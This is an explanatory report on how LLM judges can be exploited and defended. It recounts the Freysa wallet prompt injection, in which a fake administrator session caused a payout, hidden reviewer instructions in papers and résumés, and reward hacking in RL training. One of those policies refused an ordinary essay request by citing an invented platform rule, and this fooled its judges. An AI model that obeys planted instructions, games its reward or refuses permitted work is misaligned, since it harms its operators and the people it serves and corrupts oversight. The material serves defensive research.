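A game that invited people to fool a model provides better evidence of profit. In November 2024, a group of developers gave an AI agent called Freysa control of a cryptocurrency wallet and instructed it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message arguing that it should. The fee started at about $10 and rose with each message to about $450, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. Players sent 481 messages that failed before the 482nd won about $47,000.

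The winner sent a message that imitated the start of a new administrator session. In it, the winner told Freysa that the function for paying out money was for accepting it, and then offered a $100 donation. Freysa used the function to accept the donation, which released the whole prize.

The winner made a large profit, but the players as a group lost money because 30% of their fees never reached the prize. By the end, sending messages blindly was also a bad bet. If every message had a 1 in 482 chance of winning $47,000, an attempt was worth about $98, much less than the fee. The winner's message was probably much more likely to work than a typical one, since it exploited a specific confusion about what the function did. But one success isn't enough to prove this, and the game ended before anyone could try the same message again.

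All messages were public, so players could learn from earlier failures. The developers paid the prize and later ran new rounds with different goals. The game shows that people will search hard for an error when the reward is large and visible. But it probably exaggerates how easily they could exploit one at a business, because the developers wanted people to attack the model and let a single verdict release all the money.

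### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some researchers have tried to fool AI judges into giving their papers good reviews, a less direct reward than cash. Conferences and journals ask researchers to review each other's papers, and some reviewers secretly get a chatbot to do it. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints with hidden instructions to such chatbots, from authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were to give a positive review or not to mention weaknesses. The authors used white text or a tiny font so that people wouldn't see them.

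An accepted paper can help its authors get jobs and grants, and adding a hidden sentence takes almost no effort. The authors seem to have copied the idea from each other or from a common source, since many of the instructions had similar wording and a researcher at Nvidia had posted an example on social media in November 2024. The 17 papers are only the ones that reporters found, so we can't tell from them how many people tried. Nikkei also didn't show that any paper was accepted because of its hidden text.

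Some authors withdrew their papers after the report, while one defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared that hiding instructions to get a better review was misconduct. In 2026, its organizers used the same method to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They hid instructions in the papers for chatbots to include particular phrases in their reviews. The phrases appeared in hundreds of reviews, and ICML rejected 497 papers connected to the reviewers responsible.

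This is strong evidence that hidden text can affect real reviews. But getting a chatbot to include a harmless phrase is easier than getting it to recommend a bad paper, and a human editor still makes the final decision.

### Essay graders

Pupils were exploiting automated graders before language models became popular. In September 2020, the Verge reported on a 12-year-old in the United States whose short answers in history were graded by software from the company Edgenuity. After he got a disappointing first mark, he and his mother worked out that the software scored answers on keywords. He began writing a couple of proper sentences followed by a list of words related to the question, and got full marks. Other students told the Verge they had used similar tricks.

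These students needed few attempts, because the software marked them immediately and the same trick worked on many questions. The company didn't answer the Verge's questions, but its help pages explained that some answers got full marks for containing a single keyword. Teachers could overrule the software. The report doesn't show how many students used the trick or how often teachers noticed.

More elaborate graders have had similar weaknesses. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and several students built a program that turned up to three keywords into a long, grammatical and meaningless essay. Some commercial grading software gave these essays high scores. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test, later developed a detector for the program's essays. The GRE also used human graders, so a person would still have read any nonsense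 essay that fooled the software.

### Job applications, insurance and refunds

Hiring offers the best figures on how common such attempts are. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, a hiring software company, put the share at about 1% in the first half of that year. The companies may have counted different things, but even 1% is too many to be just a few curious applicants. The trick spread through social media, and recruiters responded by scanning for hidden text and sometimes rejecting applicants who used it.

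These figures count only the attempts that the companies detected. To learn whether hidden text helps applicants get interviews, we would need to know how many similar applicants without it got interviews, and how many applicants escaped detection. Many of the attempts also used older tricks, such as hiding a list of skills, that target simple keyword searches rather than language models.

Evidence from insurance and refunds is weaker. Insurers and companies that issue refunds have complained about AI-generated photos of damaged cars and goods, like the torn box in the refund example. But a convincing fake can also fool a person, and readers of public reports can rarely tell whether a person or a model approved the payment. A good test would compare approval rates for the same false claims with and without a suspected trigger, then check whether customers used that trigger more often after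 it worked. No company seems to have published such a comparison, and companies have little reason to publicize a trick that works against them.

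## Does it help to randomise, hide or keep changing the judge?

The retailer could try to protect its refund judge without replacing it, by running it several times on each claim, varying how it works, or keeping its details secret. How much these measures help depends on whether the judge's errors vary between runs, recur on the same scattered claims, or share a trigger.

### Voting over repeated runs

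Suppose the retailer runs the judge five times on each claim and goes with the majority. If each run approves a claim with probability p, independently of the others, the majority approves it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The table compares this with a stricter rule that pays only if all five runs approve.

| Type of claim | Approved by one run | Approved by a majority of five | Approved by all five |
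|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a 1% run-to-run error | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| False, with a fixed error on one claim in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| False, with a trigger that works 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| False, with a trigger that works 60% of the time | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| False, with a trigger that always works | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Honest, with a 5% run-to-run error | 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

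Voting almost eliminates rare run-to-run errors, but it doesn't reduce fixed errors, because all five runs return the same verdict. It also makes any error that is already more likely than not even more likely, which could matter in training. Egashira and colleagues' models didn't fully collapse when the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, but a majority vote of five would raise that to 94%. Requiring all five runs to approve is much better against unreliable triggers, but it would reject almost a quarter of the honest claims in the last row.

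Voting has little effect on many real verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran their probability-only classifier five times, about 3% of its verdicts on one set of answers changed between runs. All of those had an average probability between 40% and 60%, where voting has the least effect. For example, it turns a 55% chance of error into 59%. Yagubyan's judges varied more. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs, and that verdict could itself be wrong.

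In tests where researchers know the right answers, the gains from voting are small or uneven. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents, and in one comparison, taking the majority of three runs changed their accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 percentage points. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered 198 hard science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, because a few very large gains outweighed losses on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the arithmetic of voting is the same.

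*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that extra runs can even undo an earlier gain. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of runs for half of its inputs and on 40% of runs for the other half. Its overall accuracy is 62.5% with one run, 64.6% with three and 62.2% with eleven. With enough runs it falls to 50%, because the judge is then always right on the first half and always wrong on the second.

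An engineer can check whether voting is worthwhile by running the judge twice on each labelled input. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses the results to calculate upper and lower limits on what any number of votes could gain. If the two runs are nearly always right together or wrong together, more runs can't add much.

### Adding noise to the input

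Voting can help more if the input changes between runs. For example, if the software shuffles the order of two answers before each run, nobody can trigger a judge's position bias on purpose. Shuffling turns a systematic error into a random one, which voting can then reduce. But this works only when the engineer controls the trigger. The retailer can't randomise whether the photo shows a torn box, because the cheat supplies the photo.

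Randomised smoothing extends this idea to triggers that nobody has identified, as long as they are small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe it for image classifiers:

1. Make many copies of the photo and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Classify all the copies.
3. Return the most common label.

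Let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label. If there are only two labels, no change to the photo of length less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed verdict. The proof looks for the worst possible classifier with the same p, which turns out to be one with a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. Moving the photo a distance d toward that boundary lowers the label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. At p = 99%, R is 2.33σ. This is the same distance that the flat-wall formula gave for the nearest error, but here it is a guaranteed minimum for any classifier.

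The guarantee lowers accuracy, since more noise also hides what is in the photo. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of photos correctly, and for 49% they could guarantee the correct label against any change of length up to 0.5. A change of length 1 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. To protect against changes of length up to 3, they needed σ = 1, which reduced the share labelled correctly to 44% and the share with a guarantee to 12%. They also have to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

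The noise is random, but the average over many noisy copies is nearly the same every time. An attacker can therefore estimate that average and look for a change that moves it past 50%. Smoothing guarantees only that this change must be larger than R.

For most judges, small changes aren't the main problem. *Position* (2025) argues that guarantees of this kind don't yet make a model secure. Smoothing protects against small changes to the pixel values of an existing photo, but a new photo of a different box, torn on purpose, differs by far more than the guarantee covers. The retailer could try something similar with text by randomly rewording each claim several times and taking the judge's majority verdict. That might break a trigger that depends on exact wording, but probably not one that depends on what the claim says.

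### Choosing between judges at random

Game theory offers another reason to randomise. Suppose the retailer has two prompts for its judge. A torn box always fools the judge under prompt A but never under prompt B, and a wet label does the opposite. If the retailer always uses the same prompt, the cheat can always win. If it flips a coin for each claim, either trick works only half the time. This is called a mixed strategy, and it works even if the cheat knows both prompts and the odds, as long as the result of each flip stays secret.

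*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for classifiers. When attacks carry even a small penalty, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best response to the other, so one side can always do better by changing. The paper also proves that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case. According to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), a stable pair of strategies exists, at least approximately, if both sides can randomise.

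Pinot and colleagues built such a mixture, and it labelled 55% of attacked CIFAR-10 photos correctly, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag broke this defense with an attack aimed at the mixture's average accuracy. Attacks that aren't designed for mixtures can miss harmful changes to a photo, which makes a mixture look safer than it is.

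Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out exactly when choosing at random between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack. Let D be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier, but can't fool both with the same change. Randomising helps only if D is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best odds are then always 50:50, and the error rate under attack is

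(η₁ + η₂ − D) / 2.

If both classifiers fail on 40% of attacked inputs and D is 30%, the mixture fails on 25%. If every successful attack works on both, D is zero and the mixture still fails on 40%, so the coin flip doesn't help. The refund judge would have this problem if the cheat could photograph a torn box with a wet label.

In practice, D is usually small because an attack that fools one model often fools others. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, one small network failed on 58% of attacked CIFAR-10 photos. A mixture of five equally robust networks could in theory cut that to a fifth, about 12%, but the best mixture of five they tested failed on 53%.

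Retries weaken a mixed strategy further. If the retailer flips a coin for every attempt, a trick that works half the time needs two tries on average, so the cheat's cost per refund rises only from $0.05 to $0.10. The retailer would do better to flip once per order and keep the result. If the torn-box trick failed once, it would then keep failing on that order, but the cheat could switch to the wet label. Randomising therefore helps most when one failed attempt ends the search, or at least leaves the cheat worse off.

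### Rubric Dropout

A training algorithm gets thousands of attempts, so randomising can't stop it from ever finding a trick. But it can make the reward for the trick less dependable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried this by changing which criteria count at each training step:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the judge checks each one against the whole rubric. (The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria on average.)
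2. The software randomly discards a fraction f of the criteria, always keeping at least three.
3. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the judge credited.
4. At the next step, the software makes a new random selection.

The method scores all 16 answers to a question on the same selection, because GRPO compares them with each other. It needs no extra calls to the judge.

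Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make the gain from a trick that exploits one criterion noisier than the gain from a broad improvement. Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average. The first gets its lead from one criterion worth 4 points, and the second from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. In general, if each criterion is dropped with probability f, the variance is f(1 − f) times the sum of the squared contributions from each criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

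The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3, trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions with full rubrics. In the largest medical run without dropout, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The table shows the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600.

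| Questions | Model size (parameters) | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout had little effect on the best score a model reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In the largest science runs, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The difference remained when Yang and colleagues trained the largest models for longer.

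The medical gains may be partly luck, since nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues trained only the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points in the largest science runs are less likely to be luck.

Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. With the largest medical model, they tried five rates:

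- 20%: 28.7%
- 30%: 29.2%
- 40%: 28.5%
- 50%: 30.1%
- 60%: 27.7%, below the 28.2% without dropout

The middle of the range may have done best because the noise term f(1 − f) is largest at 50%, or because at higher rates the remaining criteria no longer cover everything a good answer needs. The experiment can't separate these two effects. The exact best range is also uncertain, since 20% did slightly better than 40%.

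Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout, dropping half the rubric removes both only about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This added another 0.8 to 2.2 points in five of the six settings. In the sixth, the medical model they trained twice, the result depended on which runs they compared.

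Dropout changes which criteria the judge applies, but not the judge itself. A trigger like "Thought Process:" might make a judge credit every criterion, in which case it would work no matter which criteria remained. Dropout also doesn't fix a bad rubric, because it only selects from the same criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this point about methods that act during training, and proposes repairing the rubric before training starts.

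The retailer could similarly rotate its judge's prompt every month. The cheat would then have to search for a new trick, but only if the old one stopped working. Some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro still worked on its successor. Rotation also affects honest users. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated an LLM judge's comparison of two models and found that 21.2% of the results on individual prompts changed. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, but changing the judge moved it by up to four points.

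### Hiding the prompt and the scores

Keeping the judge secret doesn't remove any of its errors. It doesn't help against run-to-run errors, because a cheat can exploit those by resubmitting the same work without knowing anything about the judge. It can make other kinds of error harder to find, because a cheat who can't run a copy of the judge has to test drafts on the real one, where each failure leaves a record.

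A secret prompt helps more against weaknesses in the prompt's wording, which a cheat has to discover by trial and error, than against weaknesses in the underlying model, which a cheat can look for using any prompt. People can also infer hidden rules from results, as the 12-year-old with the keyword-based history grader did, and so can software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that detected a judge's preference for certain keywords and began wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them.

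Hiding the judge's scores slows a search more reliably. If the refund judge returns a score, a cheat can keep an edit that raises it from 0.41 to 0.43. If it returns only "approved" or "refused", the cheat learns nothing from most edits. Attacks that can use scores are generally stronger, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

Yes-or-no answers are still enough for a patient attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, compared several attacks that see only the label an image classifier returns. The attacks typically needed between 328 and 9,731 queries, and the classifier flagged at least half of them. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the number of flagged queries matters more than the total, since a flag can get an account suspended. They write the attacker's cost as

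(total queries × cost per query) + (flagged queries × cost per flag).

Suppose a cheat needs 328 tries to find a working photo, and the judge refuses 244 of them. Each try costs $0.05, and each refusal costs another $5 in lost accounts. The search then costs $1,236, compared with $16 if refusals were free. The cheat needs seven $200 refunds to earn that back, so the search loses money if the retailer notices the trick before the seventh.

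Attackers can adapt to this too. Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, usually by making more queries that the classifier didn't flag. But *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

### Spotting a search in progress

A defender can also look for the search itself, because an attacker refining an input usually sends many similar versions of it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used this pattern in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) to detect attacks from an account's sequence of queries. Later systems compare each new query with a store of earlier ones, and reject it or ban the account if the match is too close. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one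 of them, Blacklight, cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%.

It is difficult to decide how similar queries must be to count as a match. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that successive stills from a security camera are similar but harmless. Many honest customers will likewise send the retailer similar photos of torn boxes. Requiring a closer match avoids flagging these harmless queries, but it also makes it easier for attackers to vary theirs enough to escape detection. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies both false alarms and evasion as problems in systems that compare queries one pair at a time.

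Attackers can also spread a search across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced any that Anthropic banned. The developers wanted to copy the model's abilities rather than fool a judge, but the same network would defeat a limit on tries per account, since 20,000 accounts with 20 tries each would have 400,000 tries. Some of the requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, and anyone who collects enough verdicts from a judge could train a rough copy of it.

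Anthropic traced the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other links. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise recommends monitoring patterns across traffic as well as individual requests, because an automated search for jailbreaks sets off many flags while it runs.

A monitor can't detect attacks prepared entirely offline, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. A cheat who practices on a similar public model and submits only the finished claim looks like any other customer. The retailer's best protection is then a judge whose weaknesses differ from those of public models, but the retailer can't easily verify that they do.

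### The case for openness

Secrecy also hurts honest people. A customer who doesn't know that the judge checks for a photo of the shipping label may lose a valid claim. A supplier whose contract requires a certain pass rate from an LLM judge needs to know what counts as a pass, but *Behind Aggregate Scores* notes that companies rarely disclose the rule for turning verdicts into passes. Yang and colleagues say one advantage of written rubrics is that people can inspect them.

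Outsiders can also find and report flaws that a developer has missed, as AISI did with its jailbreak search. They can do this without seeing the judge's prompt, but they need permission to test the judge and a way to report what they find. A retailer that bans everyone who submits a suspicious claim will lose some of these reports.

The retailer can publish some information and withhold the rest. Honest customers need to know the criteria and the reason for a refusal. They have little use for a score to two decimal places or unlimited free attempts, which are much more useful to someone searching for errors. A mixed strategy works even when the prompts and the odds are public, so the retailer could publish both and keep secret only which prompt it will use for each claim.

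## Does it help to use a stronger judge, a retrained judge or several judges?

Randomising or hiding the refund judge does not fix its weaknesses. The retailer could instead buy a more capable model, retrain the current one on known tricks, or pay a refund only when several models agree.

### Does accuracy on a test predict resistance to search?

Engineers usually choose a judge by comparing candidates on a fixed set of labelled answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether the judge that wins such a comparison also works well in training. They used maths problems with an answer key, where the usual judge is a program that compares the policy's answer with the key by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, often because the format was unexpected.

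The researchers therefore added a small language model to give a second opinion on every answer the program rejected. Policies averaged 55.0% on six maths benchmarks when trained with the program alone and 57.3% when trained with the second opinion as well.

They then fine-tuned the small model on labelled verdicts, which made it more accurate on the test set. Training against the improved judge went well for about 450 steps. Then the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish. The best version of the policy averaged only 55.6%.

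Huang and colleagues also tested many judges directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The first two number columns below show the judges' accuracy on answers that the rule-based program had rejected. The last column shows how often the most effective of six representative tricks worked.

| Judge | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Success rate of the best trick |
|---|---|---|---|
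| Small model before fine-tuning (1.5 billion parameters) | 68% | 49% | 25.5% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier (1.5 billion) | 90% | 86% | 28.5% |
| xVerify (0.5 billion) | 79% | 62% | 0.4% |
| xVerify (3 billion) | 90% | 78% | 1.1% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to the figures in the last column. General-Verifier is at least as accurate as either xVerify model but far easier to fool. The xVerify models give a verdict straight away, while the others write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a worthless answer can steer this reasoning, for example by opening with a claim that the answer is correct. When they trained a policy against the larger xVerify model, the rewards from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

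The comparison before and after fine-tuning is flawed because the fine-tuned judge also got a new prompt that included the original question. Zhao and colleagues found that their "Thought Process:" trick and others like it work much less well when the prompt leaves the question out. The new prompt may therefore account for some of the damage.

One training run without exploitation doesn't prove that a judge is safe either. Before fine-tuning, the small model accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, not much less than the 29.5% afterwards, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find it. The policy may have produced too few empty answers.

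Larger judges aren't reliably safer. In the same tests, the tricks worked 1.2% of the time on average against Qwen2.5-72B and 12.0% against a version of it specialised in maths. On questions from many subjects, Zhao and colleagues' ten empty answers fooled Qwen2.5-72B 51.4% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter version only 9.0%. So one model's measured resistance depends heavily on the tricks and the prompt. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ten judge models and found no consistent advantage for stronger or reasoning models. They also tried eight add-on defences, and the one that stopped the most attacks made the judge much worse on normal answers.

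A stronger judge can still help. In the rubric experiments, GPT-OSS-120B gave policies far less undeserved credit than GPT-4o-mini did. But a high test score shows only that ordinary errors are rarer, and an engineer has to attack the judge to find the errors that ordinary test cases don't reveal.

### Judges that reason

Most of these tricks are crude, so a judge that reasons at length might catch them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests that have no answer key. As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a large model (here gpt-oss-120b) served as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some predicted the score directly, while others were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before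 giving a score.

Training against any judge that scored directly led to ordinary reward hacking. The policies' scores from that judge rose to nearly 9, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Using a larger judge, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall and raised the peak before it. When policies trained against the reasoning judges, their scores from the gold judge rose as well, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

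Those high-scoring answers were useless. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, a Llama policy refused and said the platform didn't allow essays. It then added a marker suggesting its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned this request. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to warn against this strategy, but that didn't help.

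The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a benchmark of creative writing tasks, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. That put a model with 8 billion parameters ahead of Gemini 2.5. (Two other policies did less well on the benchmark.)

The smaller judges' agreement with the gold judge didn't predict any of this. In the table, 100 would be perfect agreement.

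| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Fell |
| Direct scores with the gold judge's rubrics, 14 billion | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, but not learned from the gold judge, 8 billion | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning learned from the gold judge, 4 billion | 85.9 | High, through deception |
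| Reasoning learned from the gold judge, 8 billion | 89.3 | High |

The judges that learned the gold judge's reasoning probably also picked up its weaknesses, so a trick that raised one judge's score raised the other's. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and it wasn't their teacher. When the judges reasoned, a second model no longer caught their errors. An engineer watching only the two scores would have concluded that training was going very well.

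xVerify resisted tricks without any reasoning, which seems to contradict this result, but it only had to compare an answer with a key. Liu and colleagues' judges had to assess open-ended writing with nothing to compare it to. Verdicts without reasoning may be safer only when a key exists.

### Retraining on known tricks

After the "Thought Process:" collapse, Zhao and colleagues built a repaired judge called Master-RM. They started from 160,000 labelled examples that other researchers had used to train a judge. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled it incorrect. These sentences usually state a plan, such as finding two sets and their intersection, without carrying it out. None of the 20,000 matched any of the ten empty answers used for testing.

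The fairest comparison is with a judge trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 examples, without the additions. On a set of general reasoning questions, that judge accepted "Thought Process:" 10.9% of the time, and the repaired judge accepted it 2.0% of the time. The repaired judge also learned to reject most lone punctuation marks and blank spaces, which weren't among its examples. A larger version of it, with 32 billion parameters, still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of those questions. The smaller repaired judge agreed with human verdicts about as well as the best other judges did, so the repair hadn't made it too strict.

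A 2% success rate may be low enough to protect training. According to the advantage formula, training makes a trick that works 2% of the time rarer on any question where the judge accepts more than 2% of the policy's answers. But Gupta and Joshi note that Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed inputs and never trained a policy against it.

Another study in their review did run that test. Its researchers trained policies against an unrepaired judge on maths problems, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. They then retrained the judge on tricks they had found for this purpose. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets recurred. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few very bad runs had raised the original average.

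When the researchers searched the retrained judges again, they found new inputs that the judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining had stopped the known tricks but hadn't fixed the weakness behind them, much as KataGo learned to handle only the rings it had practiced on. The new tricks didn't ruin training, presumably because the policy rarely wrote anything like them, but someone trying to cheat can write whatever works. At $0.05 per try, a trick that fooled the refund judge 8.75% of the time would cost an average of $0.57 per approved claim.

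### Repairing the rubric first

Retraining can't help when the judge applies a bad rubric correctly. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rubric for a question about the capital of France that checks only whether the answer is Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training starts:

1. A language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
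2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a second model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the changes.

This repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no change. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs where one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Most of the gain depended on writing out the bad answers. When the attacking model only described possible defects, the figure was 71.7%. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement came from better criteria rather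 than more of them.

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The advantage held when the scoring corrected for length and formatting. Yang and colleagues count this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but it is weak because the grader was GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policy fooled. The model that confirms defects can also introduce its own errors into the rubric.

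RubricArmor can remove gaps that a simulated attacker finds in time. It doesn't fix a judge that gives credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, since that judge may misapply the new criteria too.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

The retailer could also ask several different models and take the majority verdict. Running one judge repeatedly doesn't reduce its fixed errors, but other models might not share them. A panel helps less the more often its members are wrong about the same claims.

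Give each of n judges an error variable that is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose that each variable has variance v and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With k independent judges it would be v/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would make the average equally steady:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

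If the errors of n judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. If nine judges are worth two votes, then 1 + 8ρ = 4.5 and ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.3 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.440, which made the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. In another task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as correct. The correlation was 0.391, equivalent to 2.18 votes. All nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong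 on less than one item.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on this task, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this task and beat the panel by 95.5% to 92.7% on the answer pairs, but identifying the best judge requires labelled data. Different prompts and temperatures barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

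Using judges from different companies didn't help much either. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, at 0.60. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs of answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. Copies of a single model are even worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

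Weak judges make different mistakes from strong ones. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of three leading models scored 93.3% with only 1.4 effective votes. Effective votes measure how much new information each judge adds, but a panel also needs judges that are usually right.

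Some of these correlations may not reflect a shared flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will seem to err together if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The problem is clearest in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance will have identical errors, because those errors depend only on how the coin lands. This objection is weaker against Kohli's figures, since shuffling each judge's errors among items that people find similarly difficult left a correlation of only 0.06. Whether the cause is difficulty or a shared flaw hardly matters to the retailer, because a false claim that fools every judge gets paid either way.

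### When should every judge have to agree?

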